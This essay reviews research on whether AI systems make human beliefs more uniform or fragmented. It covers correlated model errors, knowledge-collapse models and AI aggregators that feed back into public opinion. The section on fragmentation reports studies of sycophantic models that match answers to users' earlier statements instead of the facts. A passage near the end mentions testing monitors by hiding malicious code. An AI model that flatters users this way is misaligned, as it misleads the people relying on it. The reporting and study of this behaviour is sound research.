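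*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether AI models' errors had spread to human forecasters. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Spiro then checked whether the site's collective forecasts had moved towards the models' estimates on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. They had, but no more than would be expected from people learning more about the actual outcomes, so the study found no sign that forecasters had adopted the models' errors.

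This is a weak test of how AI affects people, though. The later forecasts date from early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and the three models in the comparison did not yet exist. With so few questions, Spiro had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the forecasters already tended to overestimate probabilities in the same subject areas as the models did later. The comparison covers only five areas, so the overlap might be a coincidence. But if the models learned their errors from human writing, they will mainly confirm mistakes that people already share, and a second opinion from an AI system will be a weaker check than it seems.

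Most experiments on homogenization concern creative work. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who created things with AI, and found that AI made their work more alike. The effect is small. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at 0.334 standard deviations. At that size, a random result from people with AI would show more similarity than a random result from people without it about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. An earlier analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found an effect of 0.86, or about 73% of the time, even though each person's work was more creative with AI. The size of the effect must depend a good deal on which studies and tasks an analysis includes.

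De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when the task limited the range of sensible ideas than when it was open-ended. They also found signs that the convergence continues after people stop using AI. In PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they compare the convergence to fixation, in which seeing an example limits what a person thinks of next. Drafting a rule for AI laboratories is a limited task of this kind, so people who draft one with AI might converge more than people who write poems with it. But this is a guess, because the studies measured creative work and not beliefs, which can be mistaken in a way that a plot twist can't.

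Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review a wider range of evidence, some of which bears more directly on beliefs. In one experiment they describe, Indian participants who wrote about subjects such as food with AI suggestions produced essays more like those of Americans, with fewer mentions of local rituals and symbols. In another, people wrote social media posts with an assistant that researchers had slanted, and their answers to a survey afterwards shifted in the same direction. Sourati and colleagues conclude that AI narrows how people write, see things and reason. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, calls the version published in a journal in March 2026 an opinion paper, and it does argue for one side. In that version, Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody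 has followed heavy users over the long term, which is the evidence most needed for a forecast about the 2040s.

### Convergence on the truth, and older kinds of uniformity

A natural objection is that AI systems agree because they are becoming more accurate. Most questions have many wrong answers and only one right one, so systems that are right more often also agree more often.

One way to test whether different models give the same answers is to look only at their wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers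 more often, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company.

The questions may explain part of this agreement on wrong answers. Some wrong options would tempt anyone, and a mistake in the answer key makes every good model "wrong" in the same way. Still, the agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge only because they are approaching the truth, since their remaining mistakes should then differ. Where people can check the answers, a shared mistake needn't last long. Kauk's question offers no such check, so we can't tell whether the models are converging on the truth or only on each other.

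Other people object that uniform information is nothing new. For much of the twentieth century millions of people watched the same few evening news programmes, and two people who type the same words into Google see much the same links. Peter and colleagues agree that the mass media had a similar power over which subjects people thought important, but they expect a few dominant AI systems to concentrate that power again after the internet spread it among many more sources. A page of search results at least shows who is making each claim and can place contradictory sources side by side, while a chatbot usually merges them into one answer.

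Competing news outlets can also repeat the same error. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many American newspapers and television channels repeated their government's mistaken claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and competition between them did little to stop it. The error came to light because people went to Iraq, looked for the weapons and didn't find any. Direct inspection can correct shared errors like this one, but it is less help in predicting whether an AI system that doesn't exist yet will escape control.

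### Fragmentation instead of uniformity

AI might also make people's beliefs diverge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised AI, but concedes that people could lose their shared knowledge if each of them consulted a system fitted to their own beliefs. There is some evidence that models do fit their answers to users' beliefs. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that models with access to a user's history often give answers that match what the user said earlier instead of the facts. Simulated users, played by a language model, also learned facts less accurately from a personalised model than from an ordinary one.

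On this view, someone who has told a chatbot for years that AI risk is hype would eventually get a different answer to Kauk's question than a neighbour who has told it the opposite. Most experts seem to expect something similar. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 30 decision tasks in which advice from a sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with its user, moved people's choices closer together, although 82.3% of the experts surveyed predicted that it would move them apart. Participants' beliefs about what other people would choose also converged.

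For now, there is better evidence for convergence than for fragmentation. But an experiment of this kind can't reproduce a chatbot with twenty years of stored information about its user, and personalisation works mostly through such information.

A society could also suffer from both at once. Suppose half of the thousand jurors ask an AI that says 260 and the other half ask one that says 140. The average of the whole jury will be close to the true number, 200. But estimates will cluster around 230 in one half and 170 in the other, and each half will see its own agreement as a sign that the other is wrong. Averaging the jurors' votes would give a very good answer, but they may never get to a vote if they have to persuade each other first.

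### Whether competing models keep variety alive

Variety among AI systems might protect against the errors of any one of them. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a version of this idea. They divided a fixed collection of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The models in each group then wrote new text, which the researchers shuffled together and divided among them for further training. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured after each round how well the models predicted real text.

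The single model did best at first, since it received all the text instead of a share of it, but it deteriorated fastest. Counting all rounds so far, groups had overtaken it by the third or fourth round, depending on the type of model. Groups of four did best over all ten rounds. The best group size rose with the number of rounds, and with a larger model it reached 16 by the tenth. When Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in every round, all groups did better, and the advantage of variety shrank but didn't disappear.

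The models had at most about 355 million parameters, while the leading ones probably have trillions. Hodel and West also measured how well the models predicted text, not how varied their claims were. The biggest difference from a real market is that they made the models differ by training them on different text, whereas competing companies train theirs on much the same internet. The experiment is good evidence that differences between models are useful, but it can't show that competition produces those differences.

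Other evidence suggests that competition alone doesn't produce much variety. Kauk's 33 developers were competitors, and their models still clustered around 10%. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy questions with one of six models, and about 44% said the conversation had changed their views, on questions about generative AI as well as US politics. *DeliberationBench* found no significant difference between the models in the average change on any of the 12 topics. The models' effects may still differ, but switching models would probably not have moved a voter's views in a very different direction.

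Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance of getting no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them were no doubt unsuited to the job, and good judges should agree about that. But when the models all rank an applicant too low, applying to a company that uses a different model doesn't help.

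Models designed to differ from one another may give more varied answers. Peter and colleagues compared general-purpose models with ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for questions about climate change, and found that specialised models can help preserve a wider range of proposed solutions. A regulator who wants a second opinion on an AI company's safety report would probably learn more from a system trained on different material, or from an engineer who hasn't asked a chatbot yet, than from a rival company's chatbot.

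## Knowledge collapse and feedback between AI systems and public belief

Even if every chatbot gave the same answers tomorrow, libraries, laboratories and experienced people would still hold the rest of human knowledge. Over twenty years, that knowledge could shrink too. People might stop finding things out because an AI system already answers their questions. AI systems might also learn from beliefs they had shaped, so their own earlier output would look like new evidence. Researchers have built mathematical models of both processes.

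Authors define "knowledge collapse" differently. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used it to mean a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is available or worth having. By this definition, a society has lost the knowledge in an archive once nobody thinks the archive is worth consulting.

In Peterson's simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose between doing their own research, which can turn up anything, and asking an AI, which may be cheaper but returns only fairly typical findings. The last 100 findings make up public knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, public knowledge ends up 0.09 from the truth when the AI costs the same as research, and 0.22 from it when the AI is 20% cheaper. People can resist this effect because rare findings become more valuable as they become scarcer, and those who notice quickly go back to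 doing research. Public knowledge keeps narrowing only if each new generation mistakes what it inherits for all there is to know.

The AI in the main version leaves out more than 40% of what there is to find, which is a severe handicap. By Wright and colleagues' measure, GPT-5's claims were only about 16% less varied than those in search results, and when Peterson made the AI leave out only the rarest findings, the effect was minimal. But a "generation" could be much shorter than a human one, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on a Wikipedia entry edited with AI. The narrowing can also pass through human writers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who gets a list of the best films from ChatGPT and then writes the article unaided. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, but it would still spread ChatGPT's answer.

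### General knowledge as a by-product

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use "knowledge collapse" for a more drastic outcome, in which a community's stock of general knowledge dwindles to nothing. Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize for work on how institutions affect prosperity.

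The model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how bacteria cause disease. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is good. Suppose a doctor's general knowledge is right for 90% of patients and the doctor reads the individual case correctly 60% of the time. If treatment works only when both are right, it works 54% of the time. An AI adviser that reads cases correctly 95% of the time raises this to about 86%. But if general medical knowledge then decays until it is right for only half of patients, treatment works about 48% of the time, and patients are worse off than before the AI.

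General knowledge might decay because it is largely a by-product of people solving particular problems. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case mostly helps that patient, but also learns a little that other doctors can use. If an AI solves the case, the doctor no longer needs to make that effort to help the patient, and so doesn't learn what other doctors could have used. Nobody notices the loss because each doctor's contribution to medicine is tiny.

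The model tracks general knowledge from one period to the next:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (Xₜ + λ · I · e(Xₜ, τ))]

Here X is the precision of general knowledge, the inverse of the variance of the community's best estimate. I is the number of people who pool what they learn, e is the effort each makes, and λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, for example when new diseases make old knowledge less accurate. τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice on individual cases. People make more effort when general knowledge is good, because they can do more with an insight into their own case, and less when the AI's advice is accurate.

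In an example with invented numbers, general knowledge has a precision of 4, the community's learning adds 1 each period, and Σ² is 0.05. Learning raises precision to 5 and changes in the world bring it back down to 4, so the stock is stable. If AI halves the amount people learn, precision falls to 3.7 after one period and would eventually settle at about 2.9 if learning then stayed at that level. Instead, precision falls further, because people with less general knowledge have less reason to learn and cut their effort again.

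### When erosion becomes collapse

How far this spiral goes depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward for learning makes people cut their effort by about a third.

The number comes from the case where general knowledge is already scarce. If that knowledge halves, maintaining what is left takes only a quarter as much effort. People with an elasticity of 2 would still make half their original effort, which is more than the quarter needed, so the decline eventually stops. People with an elasticity of 6 would make only an eighth, which is too little, so the decline would continue to zero.

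When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI gradually lowers the long-run level of general knowledge. When it is above 4, there are two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the level of knowledge in the better outcome falls. Once they meet, only collapse is possible, and the long-run level of knowledge drops suddenly, with little warning from the gradual decline before it.

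An elasticity above 4 would be unusual. Studies of individual workers usually find that hours worked respond to wages with an elasticity below 1, although learning may be easier to give up than a job. But in the model, general knowledge shrinks towards nothing at any elasticity if AI advice becomes accurate enough, and the scenario for the 2040s has very accurate AI.

### Less precise advice or better pooling

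One of the two remedies Acemoglu and colleagues propose is for a regulator to make AI advice deliberately less precise. In their model, modestly accurate AI does more good than harm, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, so the best level is in between. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary for policymakers, calls this level a "sweet spot". If general knowledge is already below the tipping point, the regulator would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently cap the AI's accuracy.

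In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable. A regulator who overestimated the best level by a quarter and aimed for that estimate would therefore make collapse inevitable.

The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, for instance through professional networks, public forums and open repositories. In the model this always helps, since each person's insight reaches more people, who then have more reason to learn, but the returns diminish steeply. To withstand AI that is twice as accurate, a very large community would have to square its size, for example by growing from a thousand people to a million.

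### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The main evidence for the model comes from websites where people publicly share knowledge. On Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites this figure from a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues and adds that activity has continued to fall. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite research showing that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

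This fits the first half of the mechanism. A programmer who would once have asked about a bug in public now asks a chatbot privately, so the next person with the same bug finds no discussion of it. But a drop in public questions doesn't mean that programmers know less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where outsiders can't count it. Programmers may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and published the results.

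In the model, the AI's accuracy τ is fixed, while people lose the general knowledge they need to use its advice. Kallel and El Louadi expect that, if the model is right, AI advice will also deteriorate as it runs short of human knowledge to draw on, but the equations do not predict this. AI systems have become far better at programming since 2022, while Stack Overflow declined. This would count against the model if it predicted worsening advice, but since it doesn't, the improvement is little evidence either way.

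### What the critics dispute

The most serious of Kallel and El Louadi's five criticisms is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. It must vary a great deal between people. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, so they have reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well. Someone who wants a formula for a spreadsheet may have no such reason. A single number for a whole society leaves out these differences. The few thousand people who study AI risk for a living could well keep learning while almost everyone else stops.

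They also doubt that governments could cap the accuracy of AI. No company gains from making its product worse, and countries also compete with each other. OpenAI's proposed capability limits and Anthropic's delay of its next model suggest that companies may accept some restraint for safety. But a limit meant to keep superintelligence under control would probably be far above the accuracy at which people stop learning.

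The third criticism is that societies adapted each time an earlier technology raised similar fears, which is a reason to be less confident in the latest alarm. Plato's Socrates worried that writing would make people forgetful, and people later had similar worries about printing, the telephone and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi concede that earlier tools mostly stored and spread people's reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning for them. Societies have also lost knowledge in the past. Peterson's examples are the methods for making Roman concrete and Damascus steel.

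Fourth, the model's two kinds of knowledge are fixed, so it counts the knowledge people lose but omits abilities that AI makes valuable. For example, a citizen of 2045 who knew little about neural networks but was skilled at getting two AI advisers to challenge each other might judge an AI bill better than most people can today.

Hollis Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* criticizes the model for a different omission. Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period, so it has no older experts whose main purpose is to pass on what they know. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, who have helped to provide for and teach the young in every human population studied. AI advice would not make such experts stop teaching, because they don't do it for the reward that AI advice removes. Even a small number of them would prevent general knowledge from reaching zero.

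This is a good objection to total collapse but a weaker one to a large decline. Suppose everyone stops learning except a group of experts who supply a tenth of what the whole community used to contribute. With the invented numbers above, general knowledge would settle at about a third of its former level. The experts will also retire. A specialist who is 45 in 2026 will be 65 in 2046, and their successors will have learned the job with AI from the start.

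### AI as a source of general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi's remaining criticism is that AI itself produces general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose results any biologist can use. AI can also let people accomplish more with the same effort, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They extend the model with a constant flow of general knowledge from AI, which they call synthetic data. It has the same mathematical form as the contribution of Robbins's grandmothers, and it also rules out a total collapse. More accurate advice still reduces human effort and lowers the stock of general knowledge, so the outcome depends on how much AI adds. In the invented example, if AI contributed ten times as much as people used to, the precision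 of general knowledge would rise from 4 to 10 even if people stopped learning completely.

By December 2026, AI had settled so many famous problems in mathematics that *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, described P versus NP as the biggest one left. Fortnow's November post, *VP ≠ VNP*, explains a theorem that Anthropic's AI had just proved and that OpenAI's also proved. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is quick to calculate. The permanent has the same formula without the minus signs, but the theorem implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the grid's size. Fortnow called it the year's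 most important result in computational complexity so far. One prominent human research programme had approached the problem through algebraic geometry, but the AI's proof uses almost none.

A theorem like this is general knowledge because it is true everywhere and anyone can build on it. The original model's assumption that AI contributes no general knowledge is therefore false for mathematics.

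It is less clear whether people have learned anything from these proofs. In another post, *Why read proofs anymore?*, Fortnow and Gasarch recount a conversation in which neither has read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One version, written for the proof-checking program Lean, is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Fortnow says people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving something else, and they can now ask ChatGPT to do that. The stock of general knowledge has grown by Acemoglu and colleagues' measure, but a collection of theorems that nobody thinks worth reading could still count as a collapse under Peterson's definition.

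Researchers haven't simply given up. An October 2026 report in Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games conjecture. Such a race can make people work harder for a while, but only until they expect to lose. According to Computational Complexity, a group of theorists has since proposed that universities test more thoroughly whether job candidates understand their own papers. In the model, this would reward people privately for understanding, and AI could not easily remove that reward.

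### The knowledge that AI policy needs

Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best where a machine can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. Some AI safety questions can be checked this way, such as whether a method of monitoring AI agents must work if certain assumptions hold. Experiments can settle others. For example, researchers can hide malicious code in a program and count how often a monitor finds it, and AI could run thousands of such tests.

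But no machine can check in advance how a much stronger model will behave, or how a regulator would hold up under pressure from the companies it oversees. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that in fields without such checks, new AI-generated material can start to draw on earlier AI-generated material. AI's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to the knowledge needed for decisions about superintelligence.

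The original mechanism fits some of the people who make these decisions better than others. Consider a legislator's assistant who must judge whether the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is too long. Ten years ago, the assistant would have had to learn how regulators build expertise and why earlier ones failed, and would have remembered it for the next bill. With a chatbot, the assistant can get an answer without learning any of this. The mechanism matters less for voters, who never had much to gain personally from studying a bill because a single vote rarely decides anything.

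In the model, advice on a particular case is useless to someone without general knowledge. This might also stop being true if AI becomes capable enough. A near-superintelligent adviser could supply the general knowledge as well, and the assistant could do very well by following its recommendation without understanding it. Decisions might then be better than they are today, while society ended up like Onewell, where nobody can tell when the adviser is wrong. So Acemoglu and colleagues could be mistaken about the quality of decisions and still be right that people will lose the ability to check them.

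### An AI that learns from the people it informs

In the second model, nobody stops learning. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI aggregator, a system that learns from a population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to that population. Each person starts with a private estimate of some quantity and then repeatedly adjusts it after hearing from other people and from the aggregator:

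pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) · Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ · a(t)

a(t+1) = ρ · a(t) + (1 − ρ) · Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

In the first equation, pᵢ is person i's belief, Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j, a is the aggregator's output, and βᵢ is how far person i relies on it. In the second, αᵢ is person i's weight in the aggregator's training data, and ρ is how much of its previous output the aggregator keeps, so a low ρ means it updates quickly.

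Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of people's initial estimates. That average would be the best use of their information if everyone were equally well informed.

Suppose three people estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 30%, and give one another equal weight. Without AI, they all arrive at 14% after one exchange, and the learning gap is zero. If an AI aggregator is trained only on the first person, its output is 2% after that exchange, while the people are at 14%. With β and ρ both at 0.5, the people and the aggregator then move halfway towards each other and stay at 8%, which leaves a learning gap of 6 percentage points. If the aggregator had learned from all three equally, the consensus would have remained at 14%.

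The gap measures how well the group used its information, not how close it came to the truth. If the true risk were 5%, the biased aggregator would have improved the group's estimate by luck, but the group could not know this. The person who said 30%, perhaps for a good reason, now says 8% like everyone else.

### How quickly the aggregator should update

Real societies have groups whose members talk mostly to one another, and this distorts the consensus even without AI. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority makes up 67% of the population, but its initial estimates get 78% of the weight in the final consensus.

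An aggregator whose training data gives the majority its fair weight of 67% could correct this, depending on how quickly it updates. Suppose the majority relies on it for 90% of each new belief and the minority for only 1%. With slow updating (ρ = 0.99), the majority's weight in the consensus is 66%. With fast updating (ρ = 0.1), it drops to 51%, which is further from the fair share than without any AI. The minority keeps its opinion because it hardly uses the aggregator, and the aggregator keeps relaying that opinion to the majority, which relies on it heavily.

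Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the aggregator updates more slowly than a threshold speed, a range of training weights improves learning at every level of segregation they consider and for every pattern of reliance. If it updates faster, there is practically no such range. A slow aggregator largely repeats what people thought before they began to influence one another, while a fast one picks up opinions it has already helped to shape.

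Slow updating does not help if the training weights are bad. In the three-person example, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the consensus from 8% to 4%, because the aggregator moves away from its first, biased output more slowly. The theorem shows that good weights exist, but not that an AI company would find or choose them.

The model also makes slow updating look better than it is, because it assumes no new evidence arrives after the start. An aggregator that in 2030 still relied on opinions from 2026 would be useless for AI policy, however fairly it had weighed them. This assumption also rules out direct inspection, which exposed the mistake about Iraq's weapons.

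### One aggregator or many

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with several local ones. Each local aggregator covers one topic and learns only from the group with first-hand information about it, much as a local newspaper or a professional association does. In the model, local aggregators improve learning on every topic over having none. Replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because it applies the same training weights to every topic. For example, weights that favour hospital staff improve answers about hospitals but make answers about farming worse.

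These results depend heavily on the set-up. Actual chatbots don't give everyone the same weight on every subject, and one answering a question about viruses can draw mainly on virologists. The model also assumes that somebody knows which group is well informed, and that this group relies most on the aggregator for its topic. The people with the best first-hand information about what the newest AI systems can do mostly work for the companies that build them.

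Better pooling always helps in the first model, but a global pool can do harm in the second, because only the second includes feedback. In the first, people contribute what they found out for themselves. An aggregator would get much of the benefit of pooling with less feedback if it recorded experts' views before they consulted an AI and kept those records separate from later ones.

### Echoes counted as evidence

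*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a more severe form of feedback, in which a false belief becomes permanent even though people keep receiving new evidence. Suppose someone has weak evidence that a certain kind of AI is safe. A chatbot learns this opinion along with many others and expresses it more confidently. The user takes the chatbot's answer for independent support, becomes more confident, and passes the extra confidence back to the chatbot. Everyone's confidence soon grows faster than the evidence for it, and new evidence then counts for too little to correct an early mistake.

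In their model, this happens when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence as seriously as one's own. With 100 users, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1.

Lock-in may be avoidable even in a country with hundreds of millions of users, depending on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI did the same, and claimed no more confidence than its average user, lock-in would require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. That is a much stronger condition, though some people probably meet it.

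Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four social and political topics, the simulated people converged on an extreme view. But they received no outside evidence, and a language model playing a person may be more compliant than a real person.

For evidence about real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through another website. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downward at each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They reasonably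 call this early-stage evidence. An update changes a model's abilities and style as well as what it has learned from users, so a drop in variety afterwards doesn't show that feedback caused it.

People can also break the feedback loop. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI, which in turn tracks the population's average. Easy copying alone brought no lasting benefit, but people did better when they could reject a copied answer that had failed and learn for themselves. This works well in programming, where people find out within minutes that a fix has failed, but less well in AI policy, where feedback is poor.

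### What a model without measurements can show

No one has estimated the parameters of any of these models from data. Researchers can still use the models to refute general claims, such as that better advice can never leave a society worse off, and to identify what they should measure. But the same equations often allow opposite outcomes. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, get joint improvement, a stable balance or degeneration from one small model, depending on the numbers they put in, and say they haven't validated it quantitatively. In Bos and Bosi (2026), *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, errors die out if a single amplification factor is below one and grow if it is above one, but nobody knows its value for any real society. Kallel and El Louadi set out to correct social media posts claiming that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar had proved the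 destruction of human knowledge inevitable. Those posts left out the conditions on which the result depends.

The models are least informative about timing, which is crucial to a twenty-year scenario. In the invented example, if all learning stopped for twenty years, the precision of general knowledge would fall from 4 to 0.8 if each period is a year, but only to 2.9 if each period is a decade. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't say how long a period is, and it surely differs between fields. General knowledge about AI itself goes out of date unusually fast, so it would be among the first to decline if people stopped renewing it.

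Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity of effort by comparing the public contributions of teams, companies or regions that get AI assistants at different times. They would track both how many people stop contributing and how much the rest contribute. Such a study would measure how people respond over months or a few years, but collapse depends on how they respond after professional norms and training have had decades to adapt. For AI policy, the most useful measures would be how many tests and accounts of failures people outside the AI companies publish each year, and how many of those people are new to the field.

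## Dependence on AI advisers

In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, people learn less because they can get good advice without learning. How much that matters depends on which kind of dependence results. Reliance is acting on what a tool or adviser provides, like packing an umbrella after reading the forecast. Deference is accepting a claim because of who or what asserts it, without checking the reasons. Cognitive offloading is letting a tool do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, which becomes visible only when the tool is gone.

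An accountant who adds a column of figures with a calculator relies on it and offloads the sum, but would notice an absurd total and could redo it by hand. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI and deskilling, treats calculators as close to harmless for adults who already know arithmetic. A patient who takes the pills a doctor prescribes defers to the doctor, but offloads nothing and has no diagnostic skill to lose, because the patient could never have made the diagnosis.

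A legislator who asks an AI system for a briefing on the SAFE AI Act may rely on it when voting, offload the work of reading the bill, and defer to the system on whether an 18-month delay is dangerous. After ten years of such briefings, the legislator may be unable to find the weak clause in a bill without help. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that earlier technologies automated routine procedures, while AI increasingly weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. A legislator who hands over the weighing of evidence gives up a much larger part of the job than an accountant who stops adding by hand.

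### The case for deference

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that deferring to others is often rational, even if it can look lazy. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the evidence. They have good reason to think that somebody else has seen it, and Hardwig counts that as a good reason for the belief. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would run out of time and end up with crude, untested opinions on most subjects.

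Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data took about 100 person-years, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople may raise objections but must let the experts judge them. But a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. An expert's motives matter more to laypeople because, unlike a physicist judging a rival, they can't ignore the motives and test the argument.

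Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on each other but argues that a layperson who trusts them can still have evidence for the claim itself. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that public decision-makers can't avoid relying on experts, yet deferring to them tends to cut debate short. A legislature that simply accepted its experts' answers would lose the criticism that collective reasoning depends on.

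It is also unclear whether a chatbot is an expert in Hardwig's sense, which requires sustained inquiry into the question. Users often can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is based on any inquiry.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend judgment, if possible, when the best experts disagree. Legislators often can't, because they have to vote. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could do better than guess when choosing which expert to trust.

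Suppose a legislator asks two AI systems whether a company's tests show that its new model is safe, and one answers yes and the other no. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help the legislator decide which to trust: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, the verdicts of people who assess experts, the experts' interests, and their track records.

A novice can't check most of the premises in a technical argument. Goldman thinks novices can still learn something from a debate, for example if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. But quick, polished replies are a poor sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Chatbots nearly always reply this way, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that fluent language leads people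 to treat them like friends or trusted experts. A language model can also compose a plausible reply to almost any objection, so answering every objection is no longer much evidence of expertise.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a novice thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an expert who is right 80% of the time endorses it. The novice should now be 80% sure. A second, independent expert of the same quality who agrees would raise that to 94%, but a disciple who always agrees with the first would leave it at 80%. Goldman shows that even someone who only sometimes follows the first expert adds nothing if they are equally likely to agree whether that expert is right or wrong.

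In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent experts isn't true in general. It might fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow, because a large following would then be a sign of quality. AI models don't simply follow one another, but they aren't fully independent either. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models together counted as about 1.4 independent judges, so it's worth asking a second chatbot, but its answer doesn't settle much.

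Human experts have degrees and licences from people who have assessed them, while AI systems have test results, some from outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. These test results remain useful as long as the assessors don't depend on the company that made the AI and can spot a bad answer without the AI's help.

In discussing conflicts of interest, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of those sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader with both kinds of report can use sponsorship to decide which to prefer, but a legislator can't choose between two AI systems this way if both come from companies that a proposed law would bind.

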